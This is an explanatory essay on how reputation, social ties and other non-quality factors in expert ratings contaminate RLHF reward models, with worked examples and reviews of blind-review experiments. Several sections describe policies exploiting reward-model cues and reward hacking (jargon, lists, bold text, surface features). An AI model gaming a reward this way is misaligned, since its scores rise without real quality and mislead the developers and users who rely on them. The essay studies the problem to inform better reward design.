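# Social and reputational bias in expert judgments of quality, and what AI models trained on those judgments learn

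## How judgments of quality become rewards for AI models

Developers often train AI models to produce work that people rate highly, especially where no answer key exists. A computer can check a proof, but no program can check whether a research idea is promising or a short story is good, so developers collect people's opinions and train on those. Some of the most valued opinions come from experts, such as scientists who referee papers, jurors who pick prizewinning films and books, and committees that choose laureates. These experts respond to the work itself, but also to other things, such as the reputation of the person who made it.

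In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a real finance paper under the name of either a Nobel laureate or his little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, against 65 percent of those who saw the co-author's. The text was identical, so the name made the difference. The name is a *non-quality factor*, meaning anything that changes a judgment of a work without changing the work's quality. If a developer trained a model on those recommendations, part of the training score would reflect the author's name, and that part is the score's *contamination*.

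### From a rating to a reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from *preference data*, records of which of two items a judge preferred. Developers can ask judges for ratings (this answer is a 4 out of 5) or for comparisons (this answer beats that one). According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data. Developers can easily convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a question with a lower-rated one and labeling the two "chosen" and "rejected". In Anthropic's early work, judges expressed degrees of preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers kept only which answer the judge preferred for training.

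An accept-or-reject label leaves out the judge's reasons. A manuscript gets the label "rejected" whether the reviewer turned it down because of a flaw in the argument or because they had never heard of the author.

Next, developers fit a *reward model*, a model that takes a piece of work and returns a number, with higher numbers for the work that judges would prefer. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

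$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of item A, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler model in which every item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e to the power r turns this probability into the sigmoid formula.

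If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a judge should pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Training finds scores from recorded comparisons by making the average loss small. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which with these scores is 0.31 when the judge chose A and 1.31 when the judge chose B. If judges chose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best gap is almost exactly 1. The fit is equally good whether they chose A for its quality or for its authors' names. If the same judges would have split evenly with the names covered, the gap should have been 0 on quality alone, and the whole extra point of reward comes from the names.

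Last comes the *policy*, the model that will actually do the work. It writes several outputs for a request, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In the standard form that Lambert gives, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where x is the request, y the output and π the policy. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that the policy started as, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. The score that training pushes up is the *reward signal*. No judge takes part at this stage, so nobody is there to notice when an output scores well for a bad reason.

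In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this pipeline to capture the taste of individual researchers. Five language models wrote 2,000 research ideas in response to 400 real requests, and two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 without knowing which model had written it. Gu and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each researcher's ratings, using a loss related to Bradley–Terry that ranks all the ideas for a request at once. They then froze the reward model and trained a small policy against it, sampling eight ideas per request and rewarding each one relative to the rest of its group. When the two researchers compared the results with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, one preferred the trained policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, both close to the 15 expected by chance.

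The reward model fitted to the second researcher's ratings correctly ordered 80 percent of that researcher's validation pairs. A reward model fitted to ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that scored the same ideas, correctly ordered 46 percent of them. So a reward model learns a particular judge's preferences, and there is no reason to expect it to learn only the legitimate ones. During policy training, Gu and colleagues had a separate model rewrite each idea in neutral wording before the reward model scored it, so that promotional wording alone would earn no reward.

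Most developers have less control over what goes into their reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven publicly available reward models on opinion-survey questions and found that their scores were consistently closer to the views of some demographic groups than to those of others. Presumably nobody intended this leaning, and the test does not show whether it came from the raters or from the underlying language models.

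### Where the judgments come from

Paid raters are the classic source of these judgments. According to Lambert, AI companies buy comparisons from vendors in weekly batches; a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, and buyers should expect to discard a good share of the early batches. As of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders usually cannot find out who the raters were or what they could see when they chose.

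Public voting sites are another source, though their voters are not chosen for expertise. On LMArena, now called Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. The operators have told voters that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the site as saying Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that the operators release a fraction of the votes, so at least some of them are open to inspection.

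Some conferences publish their peer reviews, which provides a large supply of expert judgments for training. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, along with more than 16,000 reviewer comments, and trained a reward model to imitate a panel of reviewers. A second model, the policy, then wrote three papers per topic and was trained on pairs of the highest-scored and lowest-scored. Its papers ended with an average simulated review score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. The policy made up its experimental results, which saved the time of running experiments, so this score measures how the papers read and not whether their findings hold.

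*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws its 19,670 training pairs from several sources. In the test set, which mirrors the training pairs, some pairs compare an accepted submission with a rejected one from the same conference and research area, and were kept only if the average reviewer scores differed by at least half a point. Other pairs compare a much-cited paper with a less-cited one. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *ReviewGuard* (2026) use citation counts as their main training signal, and *ReviewGuard* acknowledges that its reward may partly reflect popularity.

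### Quality, and the trouble with observing it

Quality here means the merits of the work itself. A paper's quality depends on whether its result is correct, new and worth having. The quality of a film or novel is roughly what a careful judge would find in it without knowing who made it or what anyone else thought of it.

People can rarely observe the quality of an idea directly, and the available substitutes are themselves judgments. Xin and colleagues tested two such substitutes, review outcomes and citations, by having two people rank anonymized summaries of the ideas in 200 test cases. Their top choice matched the one implied by review outcomes or citations 84.5 percent of the time. This is decent agreement, and it makes review scores and citations hard to dismiss as mere fashion. But the two annotators agreed with each other on only 80.5 percent of top choices before they discussed their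 differences, so their rankings are about as unreliable as the measures they were used to check. The remaining mismatches with review outcomes or citations might come from good ideas badly carried out, from famous authors, or from the annotators' own mistakes, and the check does not show how much each contributed.

If a judgment changes while the work stays the same, something other than quality changed it, and researchers can measure that change without knowing how good the work is. This gives them the size of the difference between judgments, but doesn't tell them which judgment is correct. For example, reviewers who saw no name on the laureate's manuscript recommended rejection 48 percent of the time, but that doesn't make 48 percent the correct rejection rate.

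A name can also be evidence of quality. A reviewer who cannot rerun an experiment has some reason to trust a laboratory with a record of careful work, and may predict quality better, on average, by considering that record than by ignoring it. The record is still a non-quality factor under the definition above, because it does not make the manuscript any better. This distinction matters more for an AI model than for the reviewer, because a model that learned to sound like the careful laboratory would be trusted without having such a record.

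### Four families of non-quality factor

The author's *reputation* is the best-known family: a famous name, a prestigious university, a well-regarded company.

*Social ties* are different because they depend on who is judging. A reviewer may read the work of a former student or collaborator more warmly than another reviewer would. *The present and future of peer review* cites studies in which reviewers who shared a scientific lineage with an author tended to make more positive decisions. This correlation may not reflect favoritism, since people from the same school of thought may honestly agree on what good work looks like.

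*Knowledge of other people's verdicts* can influence a reviewer who has read the other reviews before scoring, or a juror who knows that a novel has already won a prize. The judge may be learning something real from the others or just going along with them, and an observer can't tell which. Either way, ten such verdicts provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

The remaining family covers various circumstances: the order in which a judge sees the candidates, the nationality of the author or judge, and the screen on which the work appears. Lambert gives an example from AI products, where users can think a model is less intelligent because it replied too fast.

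None of these factors affects judgments everywhere or always to the same degree. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues had 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either mattered. Generalizing the laureate result to every reputation cue would therefore overestimate the problem.

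### Hiding the name, and the Matthew effect

Science's standard defence against some of this is *double-blind* review, which hides the authors' names and affiliations from reviewers and the reviewers' identities from authors. *Single-blind* review hides only the reviewers' identities. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* describes single-blind review as the widely accepted baseline and double-blind review as the usual proposal for curing prestige bias.

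According to *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, committees of editors chose manuscripts in the 18th century, outside reviewers became common only in the 20th, and debate over hiding authors' names from reviewers began in the 1950s. Supporters of hiding names appealed to what the sociologist Robert K. Merton called the norm of universalism, the principle that scientists should assess a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. The practice spread to journals in management, economics and psychology from the mid-1970s.

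Double-blind review can reduce bias from reputation and social ties, but it does little about bias from the order of reading or from verdicts the reviewer already knows. It fails when the reviewer can work out who the author is, for instance by finding the manuscript online. Names also have to be hidden before the judgment is made. Xin and colleagues sensibly remove identifying details from the ideas they feed to their reward model, but some of the labels depend on citations by scientists who had seen the names.

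Merton's other contribution is relevant to citations. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he argued that famous scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. He took the name from the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given". His evidence came largely from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who were describing an unfairness that benefited them. The paper's own byline is an example of the effect. Merton later admitted that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that she should have been named as a coauthor.

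Two decades later, Merton pointed out in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* that the claim requires contributions of equal quality, and that joint papers come close to meeting this condition. One of his examples is a pair of papers that R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published back to back in the same journal and described as a full collaboration. The paper with Hubby as senior author received about 310 citations, while the one with Lewontin, who was then far better known among the geneticists who read it, received 525. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect. They may well have been right, but Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported the results of applying it, and readers may have had more use for the results.

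Merton also stressed that such advantages accumulate. Credit brings positions, equipment and good students, which can make the next paper actually better, so over a career fame and quality become hard to separate. This complicates building training pairs from citations. Xin and colleagues accept a pair only if one paper's citation rate is at least twice the other's, so 525 against 310 would not qualify. The rule excludes close calls but still admits pairs in which fame helped create a wide gap.

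## A model of a contaminated rating and what training does to it

Over a real career, fame and quality tend to grow together. An equation can separate them:

$$r = q + b\,c + \varepsilon$$

Here r is a judge's rating, q is the quality of the work, and c is a cue, such as the prestige of the author's university. The number b is how many points the rating rises when the cue increases by one unit and the work stays the same. The term b·c is the contamination. The noise ε covers everything else, such as the judge's mood, and averages to zero over many ratings. In the laureate experiment, the two names were two values of c, while q stayed the same.

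*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation for conference reviews, with the author's reputation as the cue. In this equation, a famous name raises the rating of a terrible paper as much as that of a borderline one. That is probably wrong, but the simple version is enough to show how contamination gets into a reward model.

### What the reward model learns

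Developers have to fit the reward model to r, and how much of the cue ends up in the reward depends on the model's inputs.

Suppose the reward model receives manuscripts with the authors' names on them. The best possible prediction of the rating is then q + b·c, so with enough data it will give b points for each unit of the cue, just as the judges did. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of b more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

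Hiding the names helps only if the text doesn't reveal them. Researchers at prestigious universities may, for example, use more of a field's newest jargon. Let t be the amount of jargon, suppose it is unrelated to quality, and scale both t and the cue c to have mean zero and variance one. If the correlation between t and c is ρ, the best linear guess at c from t is ρt, so the reward model adds bρ points for each unit of jargon. With b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, that is 0.3 points, even if no judge cared about jargon.

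If the input contains neither the cue nor anything correlated with it, the cue only adds noise. If the better of two papers would win 73 of 100 comparisons without the cue, it wins about 71 when b = 0.5 and the two papers' cues vary independently. The reward model learns a slightly smaller quality gap but still favors the better paper, and the policy cannot exploit the cue.

This case easily stops being harmless. If the reviewers' friends mostly work on one topic, that topic is correlated with friendship and will earn reward, even though the manuscripts don't mention the friendships.

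### Three conditions for exploitation

A policy can exploit a non-quality factor only if the factor affects ratings, the reward model can infer the factor from its input, and the policy can produce what the reward model treats as a sign of the factor. For example, if raters favor professors at famous universities and the reward model treats jargon as a sign of such an author, the policy can exploit that bias by using jargon.

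*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the attributes that reward models mistakenly link to high reward. All three meet the conditions, because they are visible in the text and any language model can produce them. The order in which a judge read the candidates usually doesn't meet them, because nothing in the text reveals it. A name on the title page doesn't meet them if developers print the same name on every output, because the name then adds the same amount to every score and training responds only to differences between scores.

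### Picking the best of several outputs

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a policy write n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that quality and the cue are independent and follow normal distributions with variance 1, that b = 0.5, and that the reward model has averaged away the noise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(0.5\,c) = 0.5^2 \times 1 = 0.25, \qquad \frac{0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.20$$

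so the cue explains 20 percent of the variance in ratings that isn't noise. The correlation between the score and true quality is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which most developers would be delighted with.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how selection divides its gains in this situation. Among outputs that score s points above average, the average quality is

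$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(0.5\,c)} = 0.8\,s$$

and the other 0.2s comes from the cue. With n = 10, the winner scores 1.72 points above average, of which 1.38 is quality and 0.34 is the cue. Picking directly on quality would have gained 1.54, so the contamination costs about a tenth of the possible improvement. Raising n increases both parts in the same proportion. Under these assumptions, selecting harder never makes quality worse.

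### Training the policy

Selection can only choose among outputs that the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes what it writes, so it matters how easily the policy can change each thing. Let x be the quality that training adds and y the amount of cue that it adds, and let the policy maximize

$$x + 0.5\,y - \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{0.1\,y^2}{2}$$

The first two terms are the reward, with the same b = 0.5 as before. The other two are the costs of changing, which rise faster the further the policy goes. The factor 0.1 makes the cue ten times cheaper than the same amount of quality. At the maximum, a little more x or y adds as much cost as reward, so both derivatives are zero:

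$$1 - x = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 1, \qquad\qquad 0.5 - 0.1\,y = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; y = 5$$

The reward rises by 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 points, and 2.5 of them, or 71 percent, come from the cue, even though the judges are no more biased than in the selection example.

In general, if the cue is k times as hard to raise as quality, the cue's share of the gain is (b²/k) / (1 + b²/k). The table gives this share for two values of b.

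| | Cue costs the same as quality | Cue is 10 times cheaper | Cue is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 (20% of non-noise variance) | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| b = 0.1 (1% of non-noise variance) | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The bottom row is more worrying because a study of the ratings could easily miss a cue that explains 1 percent of the variance. The cue can still account for half of the gain from training if the model can produce it easily enough.

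The penalties in this example have the same form as the drift penalty in standard RLHF. If a trait is normally distributed with variance v across the starting model's outputs, shifting its average by y adds y²/(2v) to the drift penalty. The example is therefore RLHF with β = 1 and a starting model whose outputs have ten times as much variance in the cue as in quality. Best-of-n selection from those outputs would also draw 71 percent of its gain from the cue. Increasing a cue incurs little penalty when the model already produces it in widely varying amounts, as it does with length, tone and formatting.

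Doubling β halves both x and y and leaves the 71 percent unchanged, so a heavier penalty reduces the amount of contamination but not its share. The cue doesn't reduce quality here, since x would also be 1 without it, but it does if the developers cap the total drift at 0.5, the amount that training on quality alone would use. The policy in the example drifts by 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75, which is 3.5 times the cap. Drift grows with the square of the change, so x and y must both shrink by a factor of √3.5, to x = 0.53 and y = 2.67. Almost half of the possible improvement in quality is lost.

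### Evidence from training runs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They trained a model on preference data with every example containing a list removed, then had it score pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list. It scored the list version higher 51 percent of the time. After they added pairs favoring lists, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, that rose to 77.5 percent. The same amount of data favoring bold type raised the rate for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent.

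Policies trained on such reward models then produced more lists and more bold text. The increase was largest when the policy kept writing new answries to be scored during training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that changing an answer's format is easier than improving its quality. They largely removed the bias by splitting the reward into a quality part and a format part, much like q and b·c, and discarding the format part. This worked because a program can count bold words, but nobody has a program that measures how much a paper sounds like it came from a famous laboratory. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out that methods aimed at known cues can miss unknown ones. It proposes having a language model identify the attributes that ought to matter and training the reward model to respond to those.

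*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a legal reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features of its text. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the two averaged 1.02 and 0.03. Almost all of the gain came from the cue, which is unsurprising for a reward designed that way, but it shows that a score can rise without any improvement in quality.

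Quality can also fall, which the worked example doesn't allow. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized outputs against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. They think the main reason is that the outputs became unlike anything in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the data, so a reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. In the worked example, y = 5 is five standard deviations above the average in the ratings. The judges probably never rated anything like that, and might find it ridiculous.

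How badly this can go depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if such errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, despite the drift penalty. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so this problem has not been established in existing reward models but should be checked for in new ones.

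Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where a reward correlates with the true goal on the starting model's outputs, but optimizing it makes the policy worse at that goal than it was at the start. The policy in the worked example isn't reward hacking by this definition, because quality rose by a point. The definition covers the worst failures but misses a policy whose rating rises mostly for reasons other than quality.

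### Reputation as evidence

An economist might object that b isn't a bias, because reputation can be evidence of quality. Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for treating group membership or reputation as evidence about something the judge can't see directly.

Suppose papers from established laboratories have an average quality of 1 and papers from newcomers an average of 0, with a variance of 1 within each group. A reviewer's impression of a paper is its quality plus a misreading, also with variance 1. The best estimate of quality is then halfway between the impression and the group's average:

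$$\text{estimate} = 0.5 \times \text{impression} + 0.5 \times \text{group average}$$

If two papers both make an impression of 1, the established laboratory's paper should get a 1 and the newcomer's a 0.5. The name is worth half a point for identical text, so b = 0.5 even if the rater has no prejudice. If each group supplies half of the papers, using the name reduces the average squared error from about 0.56 to 0.50. This is a small gain in accuracy, and it comes with lower ratings for newcomers' excellent papers.

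The argument requires the judge to be right about the averages. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, distinguishes accurate statistical discrimination from the inaccurate kind, which rests on false beliefs about a group. She also separates both from favoritism and from judges pursuing other goals, such as choosing people who give good talks.

The best evidence for the objection comes from grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Removing everyone with a stake could therefore make decisions worse. But this evidence concerns experts' knowledge of their field, which they can still use when the author's name is hidden.

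Uchida sent each of 657 conference submissions to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't, then collected citations and publication records five years later. The blind scores predicted these outcomes as well as scores from reviewers who saw names. This is strong evidence, in that setting, against the objection that names help reviewers judge quality, because the conditions should have made names useful. Reviewers saw only a short summary of each paper, so the authors' reputations could have added a lot of information. And if fame attracts citations, scores influenced by fame should have predicted them better.

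Showing evaluators a candidate's name can do harm even when they use it accurately. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models an evaluator who can choose whether to see a candidate's ability. An evaluator who sees it is too strict with weak candidates and too lenient with strong ones, compared with a standard that balances choosing good projects against encouraging effort. Blind review often encourages more effort but discards useful information, so neither blind nor informed review is always better. In the model, blind review is better when the evaluator can judge the work itself precisely.

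### When a policy can imitate the cue

Even if reputation is good evidence about people, that doesn't mean a policy should be rewarded for it. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling, a signal can reveal quality when it is easier for better candidates to send. A careful laboratory builds a record of reliable results through its normal work, while a careless one would struggle to build one, so readers can use the record to tell them apart. But a policy can sound like the careful laboratory just as easily when its idea is bad as when it is good. Training makes it sound that way in everything it writes, so the cue no longer separates good ideas from bad ones.

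This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something.

This has already happened to some signals that people use, because AI has made complex writing easy to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of preprints by the length of their sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Review scores from ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. If the signal had only become uninformative, the relationship should have disappeared, so there was probably another cause too. Perhaps authors with weak results relied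 on AI more heavily, or reviewers had learned to distrust the style.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace. Before AI writing tools became common, making an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would finish the job. Once the tools were common, it no longer predicted this. In their simulation of the market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

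Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks on the same site fell by 52 percent after the company introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that journal editors may likewise give more weight to an author's pedigree. That would raise b for reputation in ratings collected from now on.

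The employers noticed and adjusted, but a frozen reward model keeps adding b points per unit of the cue long after the cue has stopped indicating quality. Developers can collect new ratings of the policy's outputs and refit the reward model, which helps with outputs that have drifted far from the old data. But under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that repeated refitting does not reduce the kind of loss in the best-of-n example, where part of the selection is for something independent of quality. If the judges still like the cue, the new ratings will also contain the same bias.

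*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proposes a different remedy, committing in advance to give a manipulable cue less weight than the data seem to justify. In one example, the best weight is 1 before anyone games the cue. A decision-maker who keeps refitting as people respond will settle at 0.7. Committing to 0.6 gives more accurate decisions, because people game the cue less and it stays more informative. Refitting to the new data would then give a weight of about 0.75, so the decision-maker has to resist raising the weight above 0.6.

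For a reward model, this means giving a reputation cue less reward than would best predict the experts' ratings, and even less if the policy can easily imitate the cue. Such a reward model will predict those ratings slightly less well, so developers who choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out ratings will tend to choose the contaminated one.

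## Experiments that hide or change the author's name

To estimate b for an author's name, researchers have to separate the effect of the name from the quality of the work, because famous authors may also write better papers. Some have hidden names from half of the reviewers. Others have run a *swap test*, in which they show judges the same work with one attribute changed, such as the name, and measure the change in the rating.

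### Published papers under invented names

In a 1982 study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles that respected psychology journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier, all by authors in prestigious American departments. They replaced the names with invented authors at invented institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and submitted each article to the journal that had already published it. Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission, according to *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). Nine articles went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

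This looks damning, but chance could explain much of it, as Huber and colleagues point out. Peters and Ceci chose only articles that had succeeded the first time. If luck plays a part in acceptance, those articles had better luck than most, and they could not count on it again. In the extreme case, suppose that the journals accept 20 percent of submissions by lottery. The chance of at least eight rejections among nine articles is then

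$$0.8^9 + 9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.44$$

so this result would occur almost half the time even if nobody looked at the names.

Journals presumably select papers more consistently than a lottery would. When NIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two parallel committees, the results implied that repeating the selection would accept 38 to 64 percent of the papers accepted the first time. If each paper had a 38 percent chance of being accepted again, the chance of eight or more rejections among nine would be about 9 percent. At 50 percent, it would be 2 percent. If the psychology journals were as consistent as NIPS, luck alone would be an unlikely explanation for the rejections.

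Peters and Ceci had no comparison group, such as articles resubmitted under equally prestigious invented names. They also changed the authors' names and institutions together, so nobody can tell which mattered. By the time they resubmitted the articles, some findings may no longer have seemed new.

### Names against no names

The economist Rebecca Blank ran a much better-designed experiment. Between 1987 and 1989, the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. Blank reported in 1991 that referees who didn't know the author were more critical and that the journal accepted fewer papers under double-blind review.

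Later papers disagree about how blinding affected authors from different institutions in Blank's experiment. Nielsen and colleagues write that it did not change the relative ratings of papers from high-ranked and lower-ranked universities, while Tomkins and colleagues write that authors at "mid-tier" institutions did better when referees saw their names. Blank herself writes that blinding made little difference to authors at the top-ranked universities or at colleges and low-ranked universities, but lowered acceptance rates for authors at near-top universities and outside academia. Uchida reproduces the acceptance rates.

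| Rank of author's university | Papers | Accepted, name visible | Accepted, name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 149 | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Rest of the top 20 | 274 | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Next group | 239 | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Lowest-ranked | 426 | 7.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers who lost most from blinding were therefore at very good universities, and "mid-tier" understates their standing. Between the whole top 20 and everyone below it, blinding shrinks the gap in acceptance rates only from 13.5 to 11.5 points, which could easily be read as no effect. Even the 7.5-point drop in the second row is uncertain, because its standard error is about 4.5 points if half of those 274 papers went to each condition.

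Referees may have recognized the most famous economists' papers without seeing a name. This would be an *identity leak*, in which a reviewer learns who the author is although the name is hidden. Leaks are common enough to matter. Tomkins and colleagues cite software from 2003 that identified authors with 40 to 50 percent accuracy, and with 80 percent accuracy for those with at least 100 earlier publications. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because keeping authors anonymous was so hard.

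Kanu Okike, an orthopedic surgeon, and his colleagues got around this problem in 2016 by working with a journal to send 256 reviewers a fabricated study about training surgical teams to communicate better. Some reviewers saw a byline naming two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the others saw no byline. Among the 119 who completed a review, the odds of recommending acceptance were about 3.1 times as high with the names visible, according to the effect size that Tomkins and colleagues report. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly, but they found about as many of the manuscript's errors as the other reviewers did. The names seem to have changed what reviewers thought of the work more than how carefully they read it.

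Okike's experiment had no version that named a little-known author. Huber and colleagues note that part of the effect might therefore come from hiding names, whoever the authors are. This is a real possibility, because Blank's referees were stricter with anonymous papers in general.

*The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) describes a natural experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The organization sometimes replaced some of the authors' names on a proposal with "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack found in 2011 that a proposal's chance of publication fell significantly more when "et al." hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one. Both kinds of proposal had a name hidden, so hiding names cannot alone explain the difference. Simcoe and Waguespack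 estimated that status signals accounted for up to three quarters of the gap in publication rates between authors.

### Famous authors or better papers?

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. When Tomkins and Zhang became program chairs for 2017, the organizers asked them to consider changing this. They decided to run an experiment first, and randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups. One group saw the authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing system, and the other didn't. Two reviewers from each group scored each of the 500 papers, except for 47 that received three reviews instead of four.

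The chairs did not want any paper's chances to depend on its experimental condition, so every paper got both kinds of review. They also ended the experiment before reviewers discussed the papers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of names on scores but not on final decisions.

Seeing authors' names affected reviewers' choices even before they wrote any reviews. When WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, those who saw names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who did not. Their bids also slightly favored papers from top universities and companies, with odds 1.13 and 1.17 times as high, respectively.

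To measure bias in the scores, Tomkins and colleagues modeled the probability p that a reviewer who saw names would give a paper a positive score. Leaving out the attributes that had no significant effect, their estimate was

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.83 + 0.80\,\hat{q} + 0.49\,F + 0.46\,U + 0.74\,C$$

Here q̂ is the double-blind reviewers' estimate of the paper's quality, in standard deviations. F is 1 if the paper has a famous author, meaning someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications overall. U is 1 if an author is at one of the world's top 50 universities for computer science, and C is 1 if an author is at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

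Raising e to the power of each coefficient gives the factor by which the attribute multiplies the odds of a positive score: 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. An average paper with none of these attributes had about a 14 percent chance of a positive score from a reviewer who saw names. Having an author at a top company would raise that chance to 25 percent, as much as an improvement of 0.92 standard deviations in quality would. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for famous authors runs from about 1.05 to 2.5. The factor for papers with a female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant.

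*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this method can find bias where there is none. The main problem is that q̂ comes from only two reviewers. At WSDM, the scores that two double-blind reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of just 0.38.

As with the established laboratories and newcomers, the best guess at a paper's quality lies between a noisy estimate and the average for its group. With that example's numbers, famous authors' papers are one point better on average, and of two papers with the same q̂, the famous author's is on average half a point better. A fair reviewer would therefore rate it higher, and the WSDM method would count that half point as bias.

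Stelmakh and colleagues simulated reviews without any bias. The correlation between two double-blind reviewers was 0.6, far higher than at WSDM. Under plausible conditions, a test designed to raise false alarms 5 percent of the time could raise them more than half the time. Collecting more papers made false alarms more frequent, because a larger sample measures the spurious difference more precisely.

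They found two further weaknesses in the test. It assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with quality, and it treats several reviews by the same person as independent. Bidding may also have made the two groups of reviewers differ. A reviewer who admires a famous author's work may bid for her new paper and honestly like it, while a double-blind reviewer may bid for the same paper because of its title. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

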